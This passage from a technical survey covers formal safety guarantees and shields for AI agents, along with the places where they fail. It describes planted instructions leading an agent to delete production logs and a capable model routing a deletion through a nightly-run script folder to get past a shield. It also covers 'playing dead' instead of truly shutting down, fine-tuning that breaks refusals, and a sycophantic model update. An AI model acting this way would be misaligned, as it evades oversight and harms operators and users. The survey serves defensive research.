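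The envelope may also have to change, for instance if engineers add a new kind of manoeuvre. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, handle such changes with differential refinement logic, an existing extension of differential dynamic logic that can also express how a modified system relates to the original. If the original could already do everything the modified system can do, the old safety proof carries over. Engineers then often have to prove only that the changed part meets this condition, not that the whole system is safe.

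## How much useful behaviour the worst case rules out

Many of the advisories that failed the strict ACAS X check were false alarms, because the system could still have corrected them. This kind of over-conservatism can either make a certificate greatly overstate the risk or make a shield forbid safe behaviour.

### Measuring over-conservatism

For a deployed policy π₀, the excess in the reported risk has two parts:

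certified bound − H(π₀, T) = [certified bound − max H(π, T)] + [max H(π, T) − H(π₀, T)].

The first bracket is error in the analysis. The second is the difference between the worst policy in the class and the deployed one. This difference would remain even if the analysis were perfect.

| System | Certified bound | True worst case | Policy in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance agent without the delete command | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.049 |
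| Baheri and Wei's shielded grid | 0.072 | 0.009 | 0.000 (simulated) |

The maintenance agent's bound is exact, so all of the excess comes from policies other than the trained one. On the grid, where Baheri and Wei simulated a competent agent 40,000 times, most of the excess comes from the analysis.

Forbidden behaviour is harder to measure, because counting forbidden state-action pairs treats them all as equally important when they are not. The grid shield forbade about half of the pairs, yet the competent agent went around the unsafe block to its goal without ever proposing a forbidden move. A shield for the file-system sandbox that forbade only the final authorised write would make every task fail. Two more informative measures are how many of a particular policy's actions the shield blocks and how much it reduces task success. Both depend on the policy, so a shield that doesn't reduce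 one model's task success may severely reduce its successor's.

### Policies nobody would deploy

The worst policy for the maintenance agent makes ten quick edits in a row. No operator would choose it, and an operator could reasonably object to restrictions whose only purpose is to stop it.

But a policy that nobody would deploy can still end up running, as when planted instructions led Baheri and Wei's 7-billion-parameter model to delete production logs. This part of the excess therefore comes from covering attacks and future replacements, and it is wasteful only if the operator can rule them out in some other way.

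### Loose models and limited data

The other causes lie in the analysis. Reed and Lahijanian build shields for systems, such as a spacecraft, whose dynamics they learn from data. They model each system as an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a range of probabilities. Each range has to cover the learning error, the random noise and every starting point within a region. The worst case then uses the most dangerous values in every range.

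An imperfect abstraction can also use up the allowed risk. Engineers who doubt that Baheri and Wei's yes-or-no facts capture everything relevant can declare a tolerance η for how much the rest of an agent's history may shift the probabilities of the next state. The certified risk then rises by up to Tη/2, where T is the number of steps. With 10 steps, as in the sandbox, an η of 0.01 could add 0.05, which is the entire risk the shield was allowed.

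Limited data widens the confidence sets, and so does treating more outcomes of an action as possible. On Baheri and Wei's grid, listing every state as a possible outcome of every move would roughly double the width of the sets. More logs narrow the sets, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found that agents using their shield for uncertain models earned more reward as the number of samples grew.

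### Policies that see hidden information

More data does not help when the worst-case policy uses information that no real policy could have. In an example from Giro and D'Argenio's *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited*, one man tosses a coin and hides it, and another guesses the result. The guess is right with probability 1/2. A standard model checker reports a maximum probability of 1, because it considers schedulers that can use the full state, including the hidden coin, and one of them always guesses correctly.

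Suppose an agent must enter a randomly chosen six-digit code to cause harm, and it gets one attempt and no hints. Its chance of success is one in a million, but the worst-case risk is 1 if the code is part of the modelled state.

In these two cases the engineer can fix the model by drawing the coin or the code after the guess. This changes nothing for a policy without hints, and it lowers the worst case to the right value. But in general a policy picks up partial information as it runs, and the natural remedy is to take the maximum over policies that use only what they can observe.

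Giro and D'Argenio proved that no algorithm can compute this maximum for every finite model, or even approximate it to within a given error. They start from a known undecidable problem about a machine that reads a string of letters. Each letter moves the machine at random between finitely many states, with known probabilities. No program can always tell whether some string almost certainly leads to a particular state or every string almost certainly fails to, even when one of the two is guaranteed to be true.

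Suppose a policy chooses the letters without seeing the machine's state, and the particular state is harmful. A policy that does not randomize is then a string, and randomizing cannot make the worst case worse. A program that approximated the worst case over these policies would solve the undecidable problem, so no such program exists.

A smaller class of policies makes the problem harder. The backward recursion is fast because it can pick the worst action in each state separately. A policy that cannot tell two states apart must act the same way in both, so the recursion can no longer choose for each state independently.

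The proof relies on strings of unlimited length. For a fixed number of steps, a program could in principle try every policy that does not randomize. But an agent that sees one new yes-or-no fact before each of ten decisions can have any of 2,046 observation histories. With two possible actions after each, there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies, which is too many to try. Engineers therefore usually keep the unrestricted maximum, which is still a valid upper bound.

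### Two risks and one budget

A worst-case requirement can also be too conservative when the model is exact and the policy observes everything. Suppose an agent must migrate a database and then deploy new software. Each job has a slow method that is safe and a fast method that destroys the data with probability 0.06. The maximum acceptable probability of destroying the data over the whole run is 0.10.

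| Migration | Deployment | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 0 |
| Fast | Slow | 0.06 |
| Slow | Fast | 0.06 |
| Fast | Fast | 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.1164 |

Separate rules for the two states cannot allow every safe policy and block every unsafe one. If the shield compares each action's risk with the tolerance separately, it permits both fast methods, and their total risk is too high. If it forbids one of them, it ensures safety but also rejects a safe policy that uses only the forbidden method.

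A shield that tracks the risk already taken can accept both safe policies. After a slow migration, the whole 0.10 is still available and the agent may deploy fast. After a fast migration that succeeds, the remaining budget y′ must satisfy 0.06 + 0.94y′ ≤ 0.10, so y′ is at most about 0.043 and the shield blocks the fast deployment. In this example, engineers could get the same result by recording in the state whether the agent has already used a fast method, which would at most double the number of states.

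Tracking the past is not always enough. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a five-state model. Suppose the agent gets job A or job B with equal probability. Each job offers a harmless action and one that is certain to cause harm, and the tolerated risk is 0.5. A policy that would cause harm in only one job, whichever it is, has a risk of 0.5 and is therefore safe, but a policy that would cause harm in both has a risk of 1.

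When the agent reaches job A and proposes the harmful action, the shield cannot observe what the agent would have done in job B. If the shield permits the action in job A, it must forbid the harmful action in job B, which means rejecting the other safe policy. Therefore, no shield of this kind can be safe and also accept every safe policy.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' budget shield avoids this problem because the agent declares in advance how it will divide its budget, which could not be inferred from observation. An agent that plans to cause harm only in job A assigns a budget of 1 to A and 0 to B, which averages 0.5.

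In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) introduced this method for models with known probabilities. They proved that if the shield uses the exact minimum risk from each state, the best shielded policy earns as much reward as the best safe policy. In four grid games, shielded agents earned the maximum reward of 1, or nearly that, while staying within the risk limit. But they trained more slowly, especially in two games where the direct route led into lava and the agent had to find a safer one.

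### Choosing which actions to permit

Many shields don't track how much risk the agent has already taken, and their designers have to choose which safe policies to give up. Permissive controller synthesis treats this choice as an optimisation problem. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) computes a set of permitted actions for each state, such that every policy that stays within these sets meets the requirement. Each forbidden action carries a penalty that reflects its importance, and the method minimises the total penalty. It can add up the penalties over all states or weight them by how often the agent would encounter each restriction.

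The problem is NP-hard, as shown by a reduction from the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Here the risky actions are the items and the tolerance is the limit. In practice, a solver produces a series of increasingly permissive solutions, all of them safe, so engineers can stop it early.

Choosing the permitted actions at random can reduce the penalty further. In the database example, the shield could always permit the fast migration and permit the fast deployment in a random 70% of runs. The worst case would be 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.7 × 0.06, or just under 0.10. But the fast deployment may be unavailable in the runs where it would help most.

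Heck and colleagues choose the permitted actions from an agent's logs. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions and go through the logged choices in order, permitting each one if the worst case stays within the tolerance. The result depends on the order, since permitting an unimportant choice early can leave too little of the tolerance to permit a later one.

They compared versions of this method with and without memory to a classical shield that permits only the lowest-risk actions. The table gives the share of each agent's actions that the shields allowed at a tolerance of 0.20.

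| Environment and agent | Risk without a shield | Classical shield | Shield without memory | Shield with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, greedy agent | 0.125 | 2.0% | 73.5% | 96.8% |
| Drone delivery, cautious agent | 0.014 | 55.4% | 64.0% | 85.5% |
| Drone delivery, greedy agent | 0.240 | 20.7% | 23.9% | 65.6% |
| Power management, greedy agent | 0.479 | 77.1% | 92.4% | 90.8% |

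The first two agents were already within the tolerance, so all the blocking in those rows was unnecessary. The classical shield blocked 98% of the corridor agent's actions because it minimises risk, here to zero, even when the operator would accept more. Memory usually helped a great deal, but in the last row the shield without it did slightly better, probably because each logged choice applies to every visit to the same state, so it learns faster from limited data.

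### What protection costs language-model agents

For language-model agents, the practical measure is the share of tasks they still complete. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports this for CaMeL, a system that protects agents from instructions planted in the text they read. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the program needs. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and blocks calls that would break a security rule. The protection does not depend on either model recognising an attack.

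On AgentDojo, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as handling email and making bank payments, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The net loss was about one in twelve of the tasks the undefended agent could do.

Baheri and Wei's later experiment found no such loss. For all five controllers with published results, task success was at least as high with the shield as without it. One likely reason is that no task in their sandbox required a forbidden call. CaMeL never lets text found during a task decide the next steps, though this would occasionally be useful. If a user asks the agent to do whatever a manager's latest email requests, the first model has to write its program without having read the email.

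### Adapting the requirement and narrowing the class

A fixed shield for a robot in unknown territory must account for every obstacle that might exist, so it blocks routes that are clear. Corsi and colleagues' combined shields avoid this because they cover only the obstacles the robot has found. With 20 possible obstacles, engineers prepare 20 shields in advance instead of one for each of about a million combinations. In the researchers' tests, the preparation took minutes, and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds.

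The robot is still somewhat conservative, because it must treat everything beyond its sensors' range as unsafe. Under the same rule, a car that can see 20 metres ahead and brake at 5 metres per second squared would have to stay below about 14 metres per second, even on an empty road. The robot also keeps its old shield until a new one covers its current position, since switching too early could leave it with no safe action.

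Another remedy is to narrow the class of policies the guarantee covers. The maintenance agent's state-by-state shield had to forbid quick edits altogether. If the shield instead counts them and permits one per run, the worst case is 0.05, which equals the tolerance. This is a large improvement, but the trained policy would still attempt a second quick edit in about a quarter of runs, and the shield would block that edit even though the policy is safe.

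A class defined by probabilities fits the trained policy better. Among all policies that make a quick edit with probability at most 0.1 at each step and never delete, the worst-case risk is 0.049, the same as the trained policy's risk. The guarantee would cover any new version that stayed within these limits, without blocking anything the trained policy does. However, checking that a version stays within them requires its action probabilities or some other proof.

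### Loose bounds on a single policy

Analysing only the deployed policy removes the excess that comes from considering other policies, but not the excess that comes from approximation. For example, Bacci and Parker's analysis of a car-following network allows the car to be at the most dangerous point of its region at every step, even if no single journey passes through all those points. Like the scheduler that guesses the hidden coin, this analysis combines possibilities that cannot occur together.

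In this case, more computation would tighten the bound without new restrictions on the car. Until someone does that computation, though, a loose bound can still rule out useful behaviour. With a tolerance of 0.05, an operator who had only the coarse result would have rejected a network that the finer analysis proved safe.

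## What a guarantee for every policy still assumes

A wrong model of the environment can make a dangerous system look safe, unlike a loose bound, which errs on the side of caution. Proving safety for every policy does not prevent this error, because the proof covers only the environments that the model describes.

The certificate for tool-using agents assumes that the formal model includes every action, that its states record everything relevant, that the environment responds to the action and not to who took it, and that the unsafe set covers the harm. Any of these assumptions can become false when a more capable AI model or a new tool is introduced.

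### Actions missing from the list

The worst-case recursion takes a maximum over the listed actions, so it doesn't cover anything else the agent can do. Suppose the maintenance agent may only read, so its certified risk is 0. The operator then adds a tool that runs short scripts so that the agent can summarise logs. Because a script can also delete files, the certificate no longer applies to the system.

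A more capable model can cause the same problem without a new tool. Suppose the action list treats saving a file outside the production directory as harmless, and the old model only ever saved reports there. The new model finds that the server runs every script in a certain folder each night, and it saves a script there that deletes old data. The shield allows the save as a harmless write, but the data is deleted when the server runs the script. Engineers can list writes to that folder as a separate action, but only if they know that the server runs the scripts in it.

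### Facts missing from the state

A missing fact can make a bound for every policy depend on the habits of one. Suppose a quick edit causes harm with probability 0.01 if the agent read the file in the previous step and 0.41 if it did not. The agent that produced the logs reads first 90% of the time, so the logs show a rate of

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05.

The operator's model records only whether the server is intact. With the delete command removed, the model gives a worst-case probability of harm of 0.40 over ten steps, as before. But a replacement agent that makes ten quick edits without reading causes harm with probability 1 − 0.59¹⁰, which is more than 0.99. More logs from the old agent would not help, because they would only confirm the figure of 0.05.

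The operator can fix this by adding "has just read the file" to the state, which makes it possible to permit a quick edit only right after a read. Ten steps can then include at most five quick edits, so the worst case is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.049, within the tolerance of 0.05.

Baheri and Wei test for missing facts by checking whether the next state still depends on the previous state once the current state and action are known. In this example, the test would not detect the missing fact, because the previous state is "intact" whether or not the agent read the file. Including the previous action would reveal the difference, but it splits the data into smaller groups. On their grid, they had enough data to test 160 state-action pairs when they used only the previous state, and none when they added the previous action. Engineers who add a fact after such a test also need separate logs for the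 certificate, because its chance of error is calculated on the assumption that they did not use the same data to choose the facts.

A model that an agent learns for itself can fail in a similar way. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but the model has no data on the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange proposes that the robot keep estimating its model's error as it explores, and that the verifier treat the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data. The paper is a research agenda and includes no experiments.

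### Environments that respond to who is acting

Baheri and Wei argue that a file system handles a delete command the same way whichever model issued it, but people are less consistent. In the file-system sandbox, each read obtains confirmation with probability 0.5. In a company, a person would have to give that confirmation, and might approve a persuasive model's requests more often, or stop checking them after months without trouble. The probability of the next state would then change even though the listed action is the same.

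In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car whose test record may become unreliable if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

Engineers can avoid relying on an approval rate by assuming that the person approves whenever approval would lead to a worse outcome. The bound then holds for any model, however persuasive. But the bound also leaves out any benefit from human review, so the shield may have to forbid actions that review would have made safe.

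### Harms outside the unsafe set

The certificate bounds only the probability of entering the unsafe set, so it doesn't cover harms outside that set. In the sandbox, sending data out counts as unsafe only after a deletion. An agent that reads customer records and emails them to a stranger, without deleting anything, never enters the unsafe set. The certificate would still be correct even though the customers' records had been exposed.

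New tools create harms that the unsafe set omits. If the agent gains the ability to make payments, the old set contains no state for money sent to the wrong account. Greater capability can also create such harms, since a skilled model could put a subtle security flaw into a change that a human has authorised.

### When the physical system changes

Physical systems can also change while the policy and its actions stay the same, for instance when brakes wear out or a vehicle carries a heavier load. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to update the shield when this happens.

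The shield keeps a vehicle's distance from each obstacle at least as large as its braking distance, mv²/(2F), where m is its mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. With m = 1, v = 2 and F = 2, this distance is 1. If worn brakes supply only a quarter of that force, the vehicle needs a distance of 4, but the shield still uses F = 2, so it lets the vehicle come as close as 1.

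The method includes two checks after a change, and only the first concerns safety. It compares the shield's settings with the engineers' other models of the system. In the experiment, these settings are the maximum braking force, the maximum accelerating force and the mass. If the values differ, a program copies the new ones into the shield, which requires no training. The second check runs the policy behind the shield and measures its performance, such as how often it reaches its goal. If performance is too low, engineers can fine-tune the network, retrain it from scratch or redesign it.

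Stolz and colleagues trained five neural networks to steer a simulated vehicle past ten obstacles. They then varied the two forces between 0.5 and 3.5 and the mass between 0.4 and 1.6, and ran each network 100 times per setting.

| What they updated | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Collisions, mostly with weak brakes or a heavy vehicle |
| Shield | No collisions at any setting, but more interventions with weak brakes |
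| Shield and network | Better performance with stronger acceleration, little change in most other settings |

The simulation had no noise and supplied the correct new values. On a real vehicle, once the brakes have worn, the guarantee does not hold until somebody notices. Engineers can allow for this by assuming weaker brakes from the start, but the vehicle then has to keep further from obstacles than it usually needs to.

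### Guardrails that learn

Sometimes the shield itself has to learn, because its designers did not foresee every harm. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail for language-model agents that revises its own rules in response to feedback. Each rule allows or blocks a kind of event; for example, one rule blocks sending confidential data to anyone outside the organisation.

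A language model proposes changes to the rules after mistakes. A conventional program rejects any change that produces an invalid rule, or two rules that give opposite answers for the same event. It then selects one of the remaining changes that corrects recent mistakes without undoing too many correct decisions.

A new rule takes effect only when there is enough evidence for it. The program estimates an upper limit on the rule's error rate from the past cases the rule covers. If every error rate is equally plausible at first, and the operator wants a 95% probability that the true rate is below 10%, the rule needs 28 past cases in its favour and none against.

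By the end of the tests, the active rules covered about 80% to 89% of new events on three benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues measured accuracy by F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that is lowered by both missed dangers and needless refusals. On the covered events, F1 reached 0.81 on one benchmark and 0.76 on another, compared with 0.79 and 0.67 for the best alternatives. In a test that combined the benchmarks, removing the check on proposed changes lowered the score by 0.13.

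These checks do not bound the probability of harm, because rules can be consistent with each other and still allow a dangerous action. The guarantee also leaves out two language models that the system uses. One converts free text into the structured records that the rules apply to, and the other judges events that no rule covers.

As with a learning policy, a guarantee for a learning guardrail may cover only its current rules or every set of rules it could learn. The broader guarantee is easy to obtain if the guardrail only ever learns prohibitions. Forbidding more actions cannot make the worst case worse, so a certified shield remains certified as long as every state still has a permitted action.

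New permissions can raise the worst case, so the system would have to recompute the bound before adopting each one. Baheri and Wei's certificate allows this without new logs because it holds for every possible shield at once. Nguyen and colleagues' guardrail can also learn permissions, but it evaluates them by past decisions rather than by the risk of a whole run.

### Shutdown in a slightly different environment

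No model is exactly right, and even a tiny error in the transition probabilities can overturn a guarantee that has no time limit. Over a fixed number of steps, a small enough error changes the worst case only slightly.

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) examines whether an agent that shuts down in one environment, such as a test, will also do so in a similar one. In the paper's model, an agent that enters a shutdown state can never leave it.

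Their first result covers every policy whose expected reward is close to the best possible. Suppose all policies within ε of the best expected reward shut down after at most N steps on average. Then, in any sufficiently similar environment, all policies within ε/2 of the best expected reward shut down after at most N + 1 steps on average, provided no other state too closely resembles shutdown.

Here, two states are similar if each action gives similar rewards and leads to similar next states in both. Two environments are similar if every state in one has a similar state in the other.

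The guarantee needs the condition about states that resemble shutdown. Gunter and colleagues construct an environment in which every action that used to shut the agent down leads instead to a "playing dead" state, where the agent has a small chance at each step of becoming active again. By making this chance small enough, they can make the new environment as similar to the original as they like, yet the agent never truly shuts down.

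If the chance of waking is 0.001 per step, the agent stays inactive for ten steps with probability 0.99, so a ten-step guarantee would hardly change. Over 10,000 steps, it is almost certain to wake.

The second result covers one fixed policy whose action probabilities change smoothly with its input, as a language model's do. If the inputs and transition probabilities change only slightly, the probability of shutting down can fall only by a limited amount. The result holds even if the policy isn't near-optimal and nobody knows what reward it pursues.

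Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be too small to be useful. An agent that eventually shuts down may also resist shutdown or do harm first. Giving every action a 1/N chance of ending the run would shut the agent down within N steps on average, but it would not make a dangerous agent safe. Checking similarity also takes a lot of computation. For two environments with 1,000 states each, the worst case is more than a quadrillion operations per action.

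### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend formal guarantees from narrow systems to very capable AI. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts:

- A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof or a bound showing that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

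For the maintenance agent, these are the transition probabilities, the unsafe set with its tolerance, and the procedure that produces the certificate. The verifier may check a whole policy or individual outputs, and the AI's training method does not matter.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is near the bottom. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. The highest level uses no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

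They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both easy to interpret and highly accurate. The model can stay interpretable by including a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier then has to show that the AI is safe under every behaviour in the set.

A safety proof can also allow for errors in the model. If a policy is proved safe for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the policy is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.99 over ten steps but only 0.37 over a thousand. Somebody also has to justify the value of ε, which is a claim about the real world.

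### Can anyone model the world well enough?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers verified that the Perseverance Mars rover's landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

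Dickson argues that the most serious AI threats are much harder to model than a landing. For example, proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require modeling its effects on the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly notes that the function of much human RNA is still unknown.

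Dickson also criticises the proposal for promising a failure rate of zero. This is not quite fair, since Dalrymple and colleagues' definition also accepts an upper bound on the probability of harm.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) replies that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Similarly, scientists could show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a body, by checking that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. Because this test is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

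Ammann is right that safety does not require an exact model, but somebody still has to show that the simplified model leaves out no dangerous possibility. In the virus example, Dickson points out that a DNA sequence could also do harm if someone inserted it directly into a cell by gene editing, and a test for viral entry would not detect that.

Ammann's other safeguard is to compare the model's predictions with what happens, and switch to a trusted backup controller if they diverge. This could work well for a power grid that drifts slowly towards an unsafe state, but it would not help if the first sign of an error were a deleted database.

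Ammann concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and recommends it for areas that scientists already understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety involves assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least requires writing them down. Writing the assumptions down makes them easier to check, but it does not make them more likely to be true.

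### The position in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, which has changed its plans considerably. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it had cancelled a plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway.

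ARIA had hoped to show that powerful AI could be useful while operating only through a verified gatekeeper. It later cancelled a planned call for projects on physical infrastructure and turned mainly to cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not release high-risk models openly.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme plan revised in May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that let many AI agents produce verified software and other systems. These goals are closer to what the critics accept. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work. A proof about software also needs fewer assumptions about the physical world.

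Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind them. The programme therefore also funds tools to help people find counterexamples and hidden assumptions in a model before they rely on a proof about it.

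## What happens to a single-policy guarantee when the policy changes

A safety proof for one policy, like a proof for every policy, depends on a correct model of the environment. It also depends on the policy staying the same, and a language-model agent's policy is seldom fixed.

### The maintenance agent after fine-tuning

The maintenance agent's trained policy makes a quick edit at 10% of its steps and causes harm within ten steps with probability 0.049, just inside the tolerance of 0.05. Suppose the operator fine-tunes the model to finish sooner, and it now makes a quick edit at half of its steps. The probability of harm per step rises from 0.005 to 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so the ten-step risk rises to 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 0.224.

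The old certificate is still correct, but it applies to a policy that is no longer deployed. If the operator has removed the delete command, the all-policies bound of 0.40 holds before and after the update.

| Quick edits | Deletions | Risk over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of steps | None | 0.025 |
| 10% (the certified policy) | None | 0.049 |
| 50% | None | 0.224 |
| 100% (the worst case without delete) | None | 0.401 |
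| 10% | 1% | 0.140 |

An update can also make the agent safer, so a lapsed guarantee isn't evidence that the new policy is dangerous. If quick edits fall to 5% of steps, for example, the risk halves, although the old certificate doesn't prove it.

The policy had very little room to change, since it exceeds the tolerance once quick edits pass about 10.2% of steps. Deletions matter far more, because the risk nearly triples if the delete command is still available and the updated agent uses it at 1% of steps. The all-policies bound doesn't help in that case either, because it is 1 when deletion is available.

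### New actions, new states and new notes

The proof for a single policy uses that policy's action probabilities in the states it can reach. The simplest way for such a proof to stop applying is for the policy to act differently in a state it could already reach, for example by making quick edits at half of all steps.

An update can also take the agent to states the old proof didn't cover. Suppose the server has an administrator's console that the trained policy never opens. The induced Markov chain doesn't include the console, so nobody has checked what the network would do there, which is delete old backups to free up space. Fine-tuning then teaches the agent to open the console and look up settings. Opening it is harmless, and the network's behaviour inside it hasn't changed, but the backups are now at risk. An engineer who compared the two versions only in the states the old proof covered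 would find a single, harmless difference.

Notes from earlier runs can also change the policy, even if the weights stay fixed. Engineers could treat the notes as part of the state and prove the agent safe whatever the notes contain, but the proof would then have to cover every text the agent might write to itself, which is close to covering every policy.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent's policy as the product of four parts that can each change: the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow (the order in which the system calls its models and combines their answers). *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out that new weights require validation before release, whereas a robot can store new records or skills without changing its weights. An operator who repeats the safety checks only when the weights change would miss such an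 update.

### Switching between two safe policies

Some updates arrive in the middle of a run. Two policies that are each safe can then combine into one that isn't.

Suppose a robot stands in front of a drawbridge, which rises at step 2 and destroys anything on it. Under policy A, the robot starts crossing at once, and under policy B, it waits wherever it is.

| Policy | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
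|---|---|---|---|
| A | Start | On the bridge | Far side |
| B | Start | Start | Start |
| A, replaced by B at step 1 | Start | On the bridge | On the bridge: harm |

Both policies have a risk of 0 from the start. B would be fatal on the bridge, but it never goes there by itself, so a proof of B's safety from the start doesn't have to cover the bridge. When B replaces A at step 1, however, it takes over on the bridge.

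In general, suppose B replaces A after k of T steps. The risk of the whole run is

(probability that A causes harm within k steps) + Σ P_A(s) h_{T−k}(s),

where the sum runs over the safe states, P_A(s) is the probability that A has left the system in state s without harm, and h_{T−k}(s) is the probability that B causes harm within the remaining steps from there. A certificate for B from the start gives only h_T(s₀). To approve the switch, engineers need the value for every state in which A might hand over.

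Even when both proofs cover every state, the risks of the two policies can add up when one replaces the other. If the old policy makes its only quick edit at the first step, and the new one then takes over and makes its only quick edit at the second, the run contains both edits and exceeds the tolerance. The same thing happened when two shields that each permitted one quick edit were merged.

One precaution is to replace policies only between runs. This works if each run begins in the starting state that the new policy's certificate assumes. If the old agent left a database half migrated, the new one starts in a different state, and its certificate may not apply.

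A shield needs no such precaution, because it limits which actions are allowed in each state, whichever policy is running. "Follow A until step 1, then B" is itself a policy with memory, and if A and B execute only permitted actions, so does the combination. Safety from the start, by contrast, is a property of a whole policy, so switching partway through can destroy it. On the drawbridge, a shield would block B from waiting at step 1 and make it walk on.

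### Common Lyapunov functions

Control engineers call a system that moves between several controllers a switched system, and have long known that it can be unstable even when each controller is stable on its own. Suppose a machine has two errors, x and y, that should both be zero. At each step, controller 1 changes (x, y) to (2y, 0), and controller 2 changes it to (0, 2x). Either controller on its own brings both errors to zero within two steps. But if the machine alternates between them, starting with controller 1 from (0, 1), the errors become (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), and keep doubling.

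The usual proof that a controller is stable relies on a Lyapunov function, a number calculated from the state that is positive everywhere except at the target and falls at every step. Each of these controllers has one, but they can't share one, because no such number could keep falling while the errors grow. If the factor 2 is replaced with 0.9, |x| + |y| falls by at least 10% at each step under either controller. That makes |x| + |y| a common Lyapunov function, which shows that the errors shrink and the system is safe under every switching pattern.

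Without one, engineers can limit how often the system switches. With the factor of 2, the errors still vanish if each controller runs for at least two steps before the other takes over.

The same idea works for the probability of harm. Take a list of policies and look for non-negative numbers v(s) that equal 1 in the unsafe set and satisfy

v(s) ≥ Σ P_π(s′ | s) v(s′)

for every other state s and every policy π on the list. The expected value of v then never rises, whichever policy is running, so v(s₀) is an upper bound on the risk under any order of switching. It is the linear-programming certificate for all policies, with the condition imposed only on the policies listed.

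The condition gives no useful result on the drawbridge, where the state has to include the step number. B waits on the bridge, so v must be at least 1 there. A goes from the start to the bridge, so v must be at least 1 at the start too. Changing B so that it walks on from the bridge would not be enough, because B could wait at the start until step 1 and A could then take over and be on the bridge when it rises. With that change to B, the shared certificate would put the risk at 0 if A also waited whenever it was still at the start at step 1.

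This kind of certificate covers more than one policy but not every possible policy. A new version can be added to the policies it covers if that version meets the same condition in every state, including states it would never reach by itself. Nobody can check that condition for a large language model, and the evidence on how updates change behaviour comes from tests.

### Harmless training data and lost refusals

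Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. Most studies of fine-tuning measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same result for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models after training on mathematics problems, sentiment classification, or code. It treats the loss as a case of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones.

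A tiny amount of training can break down most of a model's refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), the models had an attack success rate of 0% before fine-tuning. One explanation for the damage is that some ordinary examples push the weights in the opposite direction from safety training. The researchers therefore selected the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least with the safety training. For one model, this reduced the attack success rate after fine-tuning from 83% to 54%, but no model ended up below 52%.

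Filters don't solve the problem either. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that a toxicity detector can remove openly harmful examples but lets harmless ones through.

The models acted differently on harmful requests after training on data that contained none. This matters for a single-policy guarantee because an operator can't tell from the new training data which parts of an old safety case still apply. These results concern refusals, so they don't measure the risk of an agent whose users never ask for harm, and a score of 0% on a benchmark is not a proof.

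Updates to deployed models have caused similar trouble. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o. After the release, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version.

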